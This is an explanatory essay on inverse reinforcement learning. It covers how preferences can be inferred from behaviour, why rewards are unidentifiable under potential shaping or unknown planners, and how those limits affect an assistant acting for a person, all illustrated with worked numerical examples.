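# Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and the difference between predicting choices and recovering objectives

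## How an assistant infers what a person wants from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a score for each outcome, and a computer learns by trial and error how to earn a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and suggested that IRL could help a machine learn a skill by watching an expert, or help a scientist find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

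Economists also estimate preferences from sequences of choices, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how that field and inverse reinforcement learning began separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. Cognitive scientists study how people infer what others want because people do it constantly. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down the street when she pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum propose that onlookers have a rough model of how people plan and use it to infer the goals behind the actions they see.

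Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, saw a third use for inferring a person's objective. An assistant that knew the objective could pursue it in situations where the person had never shown it what to do. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who joined this work in 2017, describes the naive plan, which was to infer a reward that represents human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with this even then. One response was the assistance game, a formal setting in which an assistant and a person share one reward function that only the person knows. By 2022, developers had settled on a cruder method, training a reward model on human preferences and a neural network to maximise that model's output.

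Inferring preferences from behaviour is still common. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of social networking sites, which use past behaviour to choose the stories, advertisements and contacts each person sees. They also describe somebody who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right. If it also treats smoking as what the person values, it will be wrong about what the person wants, which is what an assistant most needs to know.

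### The parts of a decision

A person in an office corridor wants a drink. There is a room on the left and a room on the right, with different drinks in each. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters, here where the person stands and what each room holds. The *actions* are the things the person can do, here walking left or right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. It is simple in the corridor, where walking right leads to the right-hand room, but it can be more complicated in other settings. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, use the example of a car. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function describes how the car responds to them.

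A *reward function* formally represents a person's objective by assigning a number to each situation and action according to how much the person wants it. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies what the person does in each situation, or the probability of each action.

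In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for the function that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and error. Two colleagues may both love coffee, but one checks where the coffee is while the other goes through the nearer door out of habit. They have the same reward function but different planners, so they behave differently. Conversely, two people can walk through the same door every day for unrelated reasons.

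The assistant observes the person's actions but not their reward function or planner. To infer rewards from actions, it needs a *model of the person*, which consists of its assumptions about the person's planner, beliefs and available options. The model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the true process. Models of human behaviour are normally misspecified. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) assumes that researchers can make these models more accurate but will never realistically eliminate misspecification. The reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Even if the assistant's model is right, the reward function may not be identifiable, because several objectives may fit everything the person does.

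### A formula for imperfect choice

The first IRL papers assumed that people choose perfectly. One poor choice is then enough to rule out the true objective. The usual repair is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational* (also "noisily rational" or "softmax"), choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

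Here s is the state, a the action and R the reward function. Q(s, a) is the value of the action under R, meaning its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always taking the best action. If one action is worth 1 and the only other is worth 0, a person with β = 2 takes the better one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. With β = 5 the probability is above 0.99.

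The randomness can be interpreted in two ways, with different consequences for an assistant. In one, the person makes mistakes, and a low β means many of them. In the other, which Rawat and Rust describe and which is standard in economics, the person chooses exactly what is best, but the choice looks random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. Under suitable assumptions about the unseen part, both interpretations give the same formula, so the choice frequencies can't show which is right. If somebody walks away from the preferred drink, an assistant has grounds to step in if it attributes this to a mistake, but to leave the person alone if it attributes it to hidden reasons.

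A learner can apply the formula to each step of a route or to the route as a whole, and the two can give different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies it to whole routes, so that two routes with equal reward are equally likely and a better route is exponentially more likely than a worse one. The paper compares the two versions on a small map with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. In the step-by-step version, the person first chooses between two directions, so the lone route gets a probability of one half and the other two get a quarter each, whereas the whole-route version gives each route a third. A learner that used the step-by-step version on people who choose whole routes would therefore tend to infer preferences they don't have, because of how the streets are laid out.

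With a formula for choices in hand, Bayes' rule supplies the inference. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this version forward in 2007:

P(R | observed actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability that the assistant gives to each reward function before it observes any actions. Each observed action then multiplies that probability by how likely the action would be if R were the person's reward function. Rescaling the results so that they sum to one gives the *posterior*. The multiplication assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the person is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring just to see what happens, and follows a rule that stays the same over time.

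The prior can express general knowledge about rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that concentrates rewards near zero if most situations are neither good nor bad, and one with many low rewards and a few high ones if the person is probably heading for some goal. They keep the full probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess, because a typical record of behaviour contains too little information to identify one answer.

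### Taking the person's place

To infer what a person wants, the assistant must work out, for each candidate objective, how likely the person would have been to act as they did, given the options and information they had. The assistant's own knowledge of the world is relevant only where the person shares it.

Suppose the left room in the corridor has tea. The right room usually has coffee but today has only juice, and the person does not know this. The person walks right. The assistant knows about the juice and considers two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the person is a coffee lover or a juice lover. Each type gives the liked drink a value of 1 and any other drink 0, and β is 2.

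The probability of walking right depends on what the person expects to find there:

| | If the person knows about the juice | If the person still expects coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee lover | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Juice lover | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The entries of 0.50 are for a person who expects to like neither drink and so has no reason to prefer either door. An assistant that assumes the person has full knowledge uses the first column and calculates a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50) = 0.64 that the person likes juice. An assistant that models the person's outdated belief uses the second column and calculates the same probability, 0.64, that the person likes coffee. The two assistants saw the same walk and used the same formula and prior, but they reach opposite conclusions about what the person likes.

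More data of the same kind makes the first assistant's inference worse. If the assistant watches five such walks, each on a morning when juice has replaced the coffee without the person's knowledge, its probability that the person is a juice lover climbs to 0.94. It can't detect the mistake from the record, because a juice lover who knew about the juice would have walked right just as often.

Suppose the assistant cannot tell whether the person has heard the news, and gives that an even chance too. A coffee lover and a juice lover are now equally likely to walk right, so the assistant learns nothing about taste from the walk alone. But some combinations of taste and belief do become more likely than others. A coffee lover who has not heard and a juice lover who has each get a probability of 0.32, against 0.18 for each of the other two combinations. If the assistant later learns that the news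 had not reached the person, the probability that the person is a coffee lover rises to 0.64. In a case like this, the assistant may learn more by asking what the person knew than by watching the door for another week.

Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in a larger simulated example. A walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe and may not know that a noodle shop is closed. If the walker firmly believes the shop is open, the route is best explained by a strong desire for noodles. If the walker does not believe this, the value of noodles has no bearing on the route. Their method therefore infers beliefs and preferences together. In a shorter example from Steinhardt and Evans, somebody travels to a cafe that has already closed. A method that assumes this person knew about the closure would attribute the trip to some other motive, such as a liking for walks.

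These beliefs can also be about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats some apparently poor actions as reasonable given a mistaken idea of what the controls do. For example, a person who oversteers may know where they want to go but misjudge how the vehicle responds.

An assistant must model a person's options as carefully as their beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans note that if an assistant wrongly believes a person could have done something, it may conclude that the person strongly values not doing it. Baker and colleagues found that the available options changed what observers inferred. They showed 16 people animations of a small circle moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused each one partway to ask which goal the circle was heading for. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the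 circle went round a wall with a gap, people gave a much lower probability to the goal that the gap led to than when it went round a solid wall, although the circle's movement up to that point was identical.

Their 2009 model assumes that the moving figure sees the whole maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. This simplification matters for the corridor example. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped the assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) and jointly inferred what a person sees, believes and wants.

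### Three aims

People who model behaviour may have any of three goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

The least demanding aim is to predict choices in familiar situations. Both assistants in the corridor do this equally well. For another morning just like the first, each gives a probability of 0.74 that the person walks right, so observing more such mornings will never distinguish between the two assistants.

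*Counterfactual prediction* is the harder aim of predicting choices after the situation has changed in a way not seen in the data. Suppose that the office replaces the tea in the left room with the coffee, leaves the juice on the right, and tells everybody. After seeing one walk, the assistant that assumed full knowledge gives a probability of 0.61 that the person will walk right, and the other gives 0.39. Because these predictions differ, a single observation now provides some evidence about which model is better, and a handful would show which to drop. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, already used inferred goals to predict how somebody would act when the constraints of the environment changed.

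The most demanding aim is to recover the objective, which an assistant needs when it acts for the person, for instance by fetching the drink. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an assistant that is unsure of the reward function does best on average by acting on the mean of its posterior. In the corridor, that means bringing coffee if the probabilities are 0.64 for the coffee lover and 0.36 for the juice lover. The other assistant brings juice. If the person loves coffee, the loss is the full value of 1. This loss is usually called *regret*, the difference in reward between the best policy and the one followed.

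A model can predict counterfactual choices well without having found the person's objective. A model that assumes the smoker likes cigarettes may correctly predict what this person does in a new shop, at a new price or with a new brand, but it will still misdescribe a smoker who wants to stop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that modelling people's mistakes is the hard part of inferring what they want, even with unlimited data. Researchers can check predicted choices against further choices, but they can't check an inferred reward function the same way because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody ever observes the reward function directly.

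An example from economics involves both of the harder aims. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show much about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most Danes better off. If Denmark made the change, economists could check much of the forecast against sales figures and tax receipts. They could not use those figures to check whether most Danes were better off, because that depends on whether the estimated preferences match what people actually want.

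### Copying without asking why

*Imitation learning* trains a machine to act as a person does without inferring the person's objectives. In its simplest form, it is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions, where the machine learns to produce the action that goes with each situation. Rawat and Rust point out that this does not require assuming the actions are any good. This is an advantage because a method that makes no claim about the person's reasons cannot be wrong about them.

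The drawback of copying is that an imitator learns what to do only in situations where the person has already acted. An imitator trained in the corridor learns to walk right. When the coffee moves to the left, it still walks right, because nothing in its training connected the door with the drink. A reward function that assigns coffee a value of 1 still applies after the move, and a planner can use it to work out the new route. Ramachandran and Amir make this the main case for learning rewards, and add that a reward is usually a far more compact description of a task than a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list the situations in which a reward is worth the extra trouble: the machine has to do better than the person, work in a new environment, or be interpretable.

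Steinhardt and Evans raise another obstacle to copying, which is that people and software do different things. Programs will never perform most of the actions in a film or a history book. Even for a shared task such as driving, it is hard to derive a policy for a self-driving car from the habits of motorists in the 1930s. Steinhardt and Evans do not think that IRL avoids all of these problems, since it also requires recognising the actions in a film before explaining them.

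Many researchers have used IRL mainly as a better way to imitate behaviour, and have tested it accordingly. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated each stretch of road as a state and estimated how much the drivers disliked various kinds of road and turn. On trips held back from training, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. This is good evidence that the estimates help to predict routes in the city the model was trained on, which is the first of the three aims.

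Matching the drivers' routes is much weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted than about which routes they will take. The method adjusts its reward until the routes it generates contain, on average, the same mix of roads and turns as the drivers' own. If the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of those same features, the generated routes earn as much reward on average as the drivers' routes. Ziebart and colleagues note that this holds whatever the true weights are. The guarantee is useful for imitating the drivers, but it also means that even a perfect match in behaviour can fail to tell an assistant what the weights are.

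## Theory: what behaviour leaves undetermined when the person is rational

An observer who watches a person for long enough can learn that person's policy to any desired accuracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if the person keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which they take each action converges to the true probability. But even if the observer knows the exact policy, the planner, the discount factor and where each action leads, infinitely many reward functions are still consistent with the behaviour. An unknown planner causes further problems, which the next section covers.

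### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of these candidates differ in ways that hardly matter. In a process that goes on indefinitely, adding 5 to the reward for every action makes every plan better by the same amount, so no choice changes. Doubling every reward also changes nothing for a person who always takes the best action. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who knows β can work out the scale of the rewards. An observer who doesn't know β can recover only the product of the two. Neither change affects which plan is best in any environment, so an assistant doesn't need to detect them.

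The more serious ambiguity is about when rewards arrive. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(next state)] − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor and E[…] is the average over the states that the action may lead to. An action that leads to some state now earns an extra γ × h(that state) at once. Whatever the person does next costs h(that state), and because this cost comes one step later, discounting shrinks it to γ × h(that state). The two cancel. All that remains is −h of the state where the person started, which is the same for every plan. Ng, Harada and Russell described this change in 1999, and researchers call it potential shaping.

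In a simple example, a person moves between two rooms, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. In A, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the person there, while "left" gives 0 and leads to B. The only action in B is "return", which gives 0 and leads back to A. Starting in A, a person who always stays gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A person who goes left, returns and then stays for ever gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so staying is better by 1.9.

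Now set h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The altered rewards are:

- stay: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- return: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

Under these numbers, the person loves going through the door and hates coming back. But staying forever still earns 10, and going through the door, coming back and then staying earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. The person's behaviour in these rooms can't show which set of numbers is right.

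Cao and colleagues count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value of h for each state. The two rooms have three rewards and one informative frequency (how often the person stays in A), so two numbers are free.

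They also prove that, for a person who chooses noisily, this family contains every reward that fits. In their model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied. This gives the softmax formula, where the value of each action includes future bonuses. The percentages below use this model with β = 1.

Random errors in a person's choices help an observer infer their preferences, because how often the person takes the second-best action shows how much worse it is. If the person never errs, the observer learns only which action is best. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that in this case a reward function with the same value everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal.

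### An estimate that always fits

One reward function fits any noisy policy perfectly and takes a single line to compute:

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Rawat and Rust use this estimate to show that a perfect fit proves little. Under r̂ every state has a value of zero, so the person has no reason to prefer one action to another for its future consequences, and the softmax formula reproduces π exactly. The estimate is a case of the altered reward above, with h equal to the person's own value function, meaning the total they expect from each state onwards.

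In the two rooms, the person stays in A 88% of the time, so taking the logarithm of each action's probability gives estimates of −0.13 for "stay" and −2.14 for "left". "Return" gets 0, the highest possible score, because the person in B has no alternative and the logarithm of 1 is 0. An observer who took these numbers as preferences would conclude that people like no action more than one they have no choice about.

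### Locking the door

Now somebody locks the door. The person can still choose "left" and push at the handle, but this leaves them in A. All three reward functions fitted the old behaviour equally well, and they now give three different forecasts:

| Reward function | Stay | Left | Return | Chance of staying, door open | Chance of staying, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
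| Altered, with h(B) = 10 | 1 | 9 | −10 | 0.88 | below 0.001 |
| Log-probability | −0.13 | −2.14 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Under the true reward, the best plan is still to stay. The real person pushes at the door somewhat more often than before, because a wrong move now wastes one step instead of two. Under the altered reward, "left" gives 9 every time and the penalty of 10 for coming back never applies, so the best plan is to push at the locked door forever. An assistant that followed this plan on the person's behalf would get a true reward of 0, while staying would have given 10. The log-probability estimate predicts no change. Its reward for "left" includes a deduction for the time lost on a trip to B, and the deduction remains even when the trip is no longer possible.

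Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as the reason for wanting the actual reward rather than any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

The forecast is correct if the altered reward attaches to outcomes rather than actions. If the 9 is the reward for arriving in B, then pushing at a locked door yields nothing. When the h terms depend on the state the person actually reaches, altering the reward does not change the best policies in any environment. But the observer never saw anybody push at the door and remain in A, so the old behaviour contains no information about what that outcome is worth.

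Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a slippery floor to show that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. A person who tries to step right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right. Their behaviour then reveals only the average reward over the three squares. One reward function might assign 1 to each square, while another might assign −1 to the square directly to the right and 3 and 1 to the diagonal squares, so that both average 1. Skalse sets the remaining rewards so that both functions produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. When the floor dries and people land where they aim, they step right under one function and left under the other.

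The ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse proves that all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational person, or the noisy person in Cao and colleagues' model, rank every possible policy in the same order in the environment where the person was observed. An assistant working in the two rooms with the door open could therefore use any row of the table and do equally well. A perfectly optimal person's policy is less informative. It is enough to find a best policy but, outside trivial cases, not enough to rank the others.

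No such guarantee carries over to a new environment, however similar. Skalse measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the transitions differ for even one action in one state, rewards that were indistinguishable before can be a distance of 1 apart, because h can be as large as one likes. Suppose the door merely jams one time in 100. With h(B) = 10, the best plan under the altered reward is still to stay. With h(B) = 1,000, "left" gives a reward of 900 and "return" gives a penalty of 1,000. Each jam then lets the person avoid a later penalty worth 900 after discounting. That is an average gain of 9 per attempt, compared with 1 for staying.

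As a sensible defence, an assistant could adopt a prior that treats rewards of 900 and −1,000 as very unlikely. But as Skalse notes, when the data cannot identify the answer, no amount of data removes the prior's influence. The assistant would therefore rely on its prior for the part of the answer that matters after the change.

### What restores the missing numbers

Behaviour leaves one number undetermined in each state, which an observer can supply. Economists do this by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In the two-room example, suppose the observer knows that "left" and "return" both have a reward of 0. The observer can then infer from the 88% frequency that "stay" has a reward of exactly 1. Rawat and Rust describe an application to serialised fiction in which the researchers use giving up on the story as the anchor and assume its reward is 0.

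The recovered rewards then depend on the anchor. Suppose the walk back from B is tiring and has a true reward of −1, but the observer still assumes 0. The model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so the original record can't reveal the mistake, but its estimate for "stay" rises from 1 to 1.47. With the door locked, it predicts that the person will stay 81% of the time, when the true figure is 73%.

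Watching the same person in a second environment replaces this assumption with evidence. With the door locked, both actions keep the person in A, so the future is the same either way. The 73% to 27% split between "stay" and "left" therefore shows that the reward for "stay" is 1 higher. When the door is open, the person avoids "left" more strongly. The difference shows how much worse it is for the person to visit B than to remain in A, which implies that the reward for "return" is also 1 lower than the reward for "stay". The observer now knows the whole reward function up to a constant.

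Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two environments differ enough that no change in reward, other than adding a constant, can take the h form in both. They warn that the answer may be unstable even then. If the environments differ only in a door that jams one time in 100, small errors in the estimated frequencies turn into large errors in the reward. The theorem also assumes that the person wants the same things in both environments and knows how each one works.

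Observing two people who plan over different horizons can serve the same purpose. The altered reward adds 9 now and subtracts 10 a step later, and these cancel only for somebody with a discount factor of 0.9. Somebody with a discount factor of 0.5 would count the later loss as only 5, so the door would seem worthwhile. This impatient person stays 83% of the time under the true reward and only 17% under the altered one, so a short period of observation would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this case, in which two experts act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite a later result that different planning horizons can identify the discount factors along with the rewards. This approach assumes that the patient person and the impatient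 one want exactly the same things, which is hard to believe of most pairs of people.

A deadline can also help the observer recover rewards. The last choice before it reflects only immediate reward, provided the observer knows what the person receives at the end. By comparing that choice with earlier ones, the observer can work backwards to the other rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this requires enough variety in the routes a person can take. If the person must alternate between two groups of states, for example, an observer could add some amount to the rewards in one group and subtract a matching amount in the other without changing any choice.

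All of these remedies take the person's beliefs as given. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the actual frequencies, which an observer can estimate. Without some such assumption, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can again explain the same behaviour, as in the office corridor. Somebody who stays 88% of the time might have the true reward and know that the door is open, or might believe that it is locked and prefer "stay" to "left" by 2.01. Researchers can also assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing) and uses the direction of their serves to infer what they believe about their chances.

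Restricting the form of the reward function is an easier way to get a unique answer, but the answer may be wrong. If the observer assumes that reward depends only on which room the person is in, only one reward function, up to a constant, fits the 88% perfectly, and it makes being in A worth 2.11 more than being in B. With the door locked, both actions leave the person in A, so this model forecasts an even split between them. The forecast is wrong because the person likes the action "stay", not the room. When the restriction is true, it can be useful. Rawat and Rust recount a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. An imitation method failed completely, while a method that separated reward from the effects of the environment allowed the robot to learn a new way of crawling.

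Kim and colleagues instead use several imperfect demonstrators. The observer specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is sure to shrink it if the newcomer tries enough things that nobody has tried before and has a low enough limit. A constant reward always remains, however, because nobody falls short under it, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the rewards in the set. If any limit is too strict, the method may also exclude the true reward.

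### Forecasts that survive the ambiguity

Sometimes an observer doesn't need the true reward, because every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same forecast. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this happens. One case is adding a fixed amount to some payoffs. If somebody offers the person in room A a bonus of 0.5 for every trip through the door, all three reward functions in the table give the same fall in staying, from 88% to 83%. Another case is removing an action. If a builder bricks up the doorway so that "left" is no longer an option, the three forecasts again match. They differ only when the person can still choose "left" and it leads somewhere new.

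Forecasts are generally not safe when transitions change, when payoffs change proportionally, or when one group of people acquires another group's payoffs. Proportional changes are easy to overlook. Halving the payoff for "left" has no effect under the true reward, where that payoff is 0, but lowers it by 4.5 under the altered reward.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm that decides when to enter and leave a market to show how assumptions about missing data can distort a policy forecast. Researchers seldom have data on entry costs, fixed operating costs or the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves, so they usually set one of these to zero. If they set fixed costs to zero, estimated profits come out too high, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values must also rise to match the firm's observed behaviour. The model still fits that behaviour perfectly, but a subsidy for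 a percentage of entry costs is now too large, and the simulated firm enters and leaves repeatedly to profit from it. If researchers set the scrap value to zero instead, the forecast can even have the wrong sign.

Their second application is to American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added resale prices, which reflect what owners expect to earn from the land in future. These prices are evidence about the value function, which choices alone do not determine, and the researchers used them to reject the assumption that those costs were zero. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might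 cause.

An observer can check in advance which kind of forecast they are making, because the test uses the transitions, not the unknown rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that even when the data determine how people will respond to a change, the data may not determine how much better or worse off it will make them. For an assistant that has to choose between changes on a person's behalf, the effect on the person's welfare matters more than their response.

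### When patience changes with the delay

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. Skalse cites a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, with value falling steeply at first and more slowly later. If a reward t days away has weight 1 / (1 + t), a payment of 10 today beats 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5. If both payments are delayed by ten days, the preference reverses, because the 10 is now worth 0.91 and the 15 is worth 1.25. Such a person may plan to wait for the 15 but take the 10 when it becomes available.

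*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to people who do not discount exponentially. With exponential discounting, any reward that fits the person's behaviour leads to an optimal policy in the environment where the person was observed. With other forms of discounting, behaviour does not in general contain enough information to find even that policy. Copying the person is also no longer a reliable fallback for the assistant, because what the person does on the day may not be best by the standard of their own earlier plan, and copying it would reproduce the lapse.

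### When the beliefs are missing instead

In the two rooms, the observer knew the person's beliefs but not the reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the opposite case. Their observer sees how well each decision turns out by the agent's own measure, and assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it has been acting. The observer doesn't know the agent's model of why those effects occur. The paper is about AI systems, but its argument requires only an agent that chooses what it believes is best.

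Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing records, 40% of patients have that level naturally. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The records don't show how the other 60% would fare at that level. If everyone takes the second drug, the system could expect treatment 1 to succeed for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. The system could choose either treatment, even though treatment 1 did better among the recorded patients with that blood pressure.

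Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Whether the observer can rule out a decision depends largely on how common the new condition was before the change. If that blood pressure had occurred naturally in more than two-thirds of the patients, with the same success rates, the worst case for treatment 1 would beat the best case for treatment 0, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Records from several environments also narrow the range between the worst and best cases. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision from past behaviour.

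Bellot and colleagues then loosen their assumptions. If the system's beliefs may differ slightly from the recorded frequencies, the range for treatment 1's advantage widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. They also consider a system that pursues something other than the recorded outcome. If this private objective is met in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded treatment succeeds, the range is from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the private objective relates to the recorded outcome, the range is from −1 to 1, the same as before any behaviour was observed.

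## Theory: what behaviour leaves undetermined when the person makes mistakes

In the example of the two rooms, the observer knew how the person turned rewards into choices, including how noisy the choices were. An assistant to a real person has to infer this from the same behaviour it uses to infer the rewards. To isolate this difficulty, Christiano imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant has to find a reasonable account, even an approximate one, of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real assistant would have less data and less computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

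Suppose somebody works on the fourth floor and always takes the stairs. The table says "stairs" for ordinary mornings, for mornings when the person is carrying a heavy box and for mornings when the person has a sprained ankle. An assistant that follows this table will do exactly what the person would have done. One of the usual reasons for inferring a reward is to cope with new situations, but the table already covers every situation.

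To be more useful than a copy, the assistant has to choose differently from the table in some cases, perhaps by calling the lift when the person has a sprained ankle. To do this, it has to judge that climbing with a sprained ankle is a mistake and that climbing on other mornings is not. The table does not show which choices are mistakes. Christiano calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the behaviour the assistant keeps and discards.

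Two models can make all the same predictions and still differ on which actions were mistakes, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, doesn't help here. Most error models in IRL are very simple. For example, some assume that people choose at random but favour better actions. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it may well be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by what they want. He expects that describing how people fall short of rationality will be no easier than describing their behaviour completely.

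### Any objective fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that Christiano's problem cannot be solved from behaviour alone. The proof is in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper on Occam's razor. They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function, which together give a policy, p(R). A pair is *compatible* if p(R) equals the person's actual policy, π. Like Christiano, they assume that the observer already knows π in full. To keep the proofs short, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same state, though the results hold without this.

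Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The person on the stairs may therefore love the lift and have a planner that leads to the stairs regardless. The observer can learn slightly more about the planner, because the behaviour rules out any planner that could never lead to the stairs. But each remaining planner would produce the observed behaviour under some reward.

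Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching the person in a second environment doesn't help here, although it let the observer recover the missing numbers in the previous section, where the planner was known. If the person takes the lift at the railway station, the observer can explain this by adding a rule about stations to the planner, whatever reward they assume.

The second theorem shows how this ignorance limits an assistant that acts for the person. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its worst-case regret over all possible rewards is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues had proved a similar bound in 2017 for machines that observe a corrupted reward.

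A single choice between stairs and lift shows where the half comes from. Suppose R gives the stairs 1 and the lift −1, while −R gives the reverse. An assistant that chooses the stairs has a regret of 0 if R is the true reward and 2 if −R is. If it chooses the lift, these regrets are swapped. An assistant that tosses a coin gets 0 on average under either reward, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum.

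The general proof uses the same pair of rewards. A policy that earns v under R earns −v under −R, so its regrets under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy can earn under R. At least one of those regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. Both rewards are compatible with everything the person does, so the assistant can't rule out either by watching, and it could toss its coin without observing the person at all.

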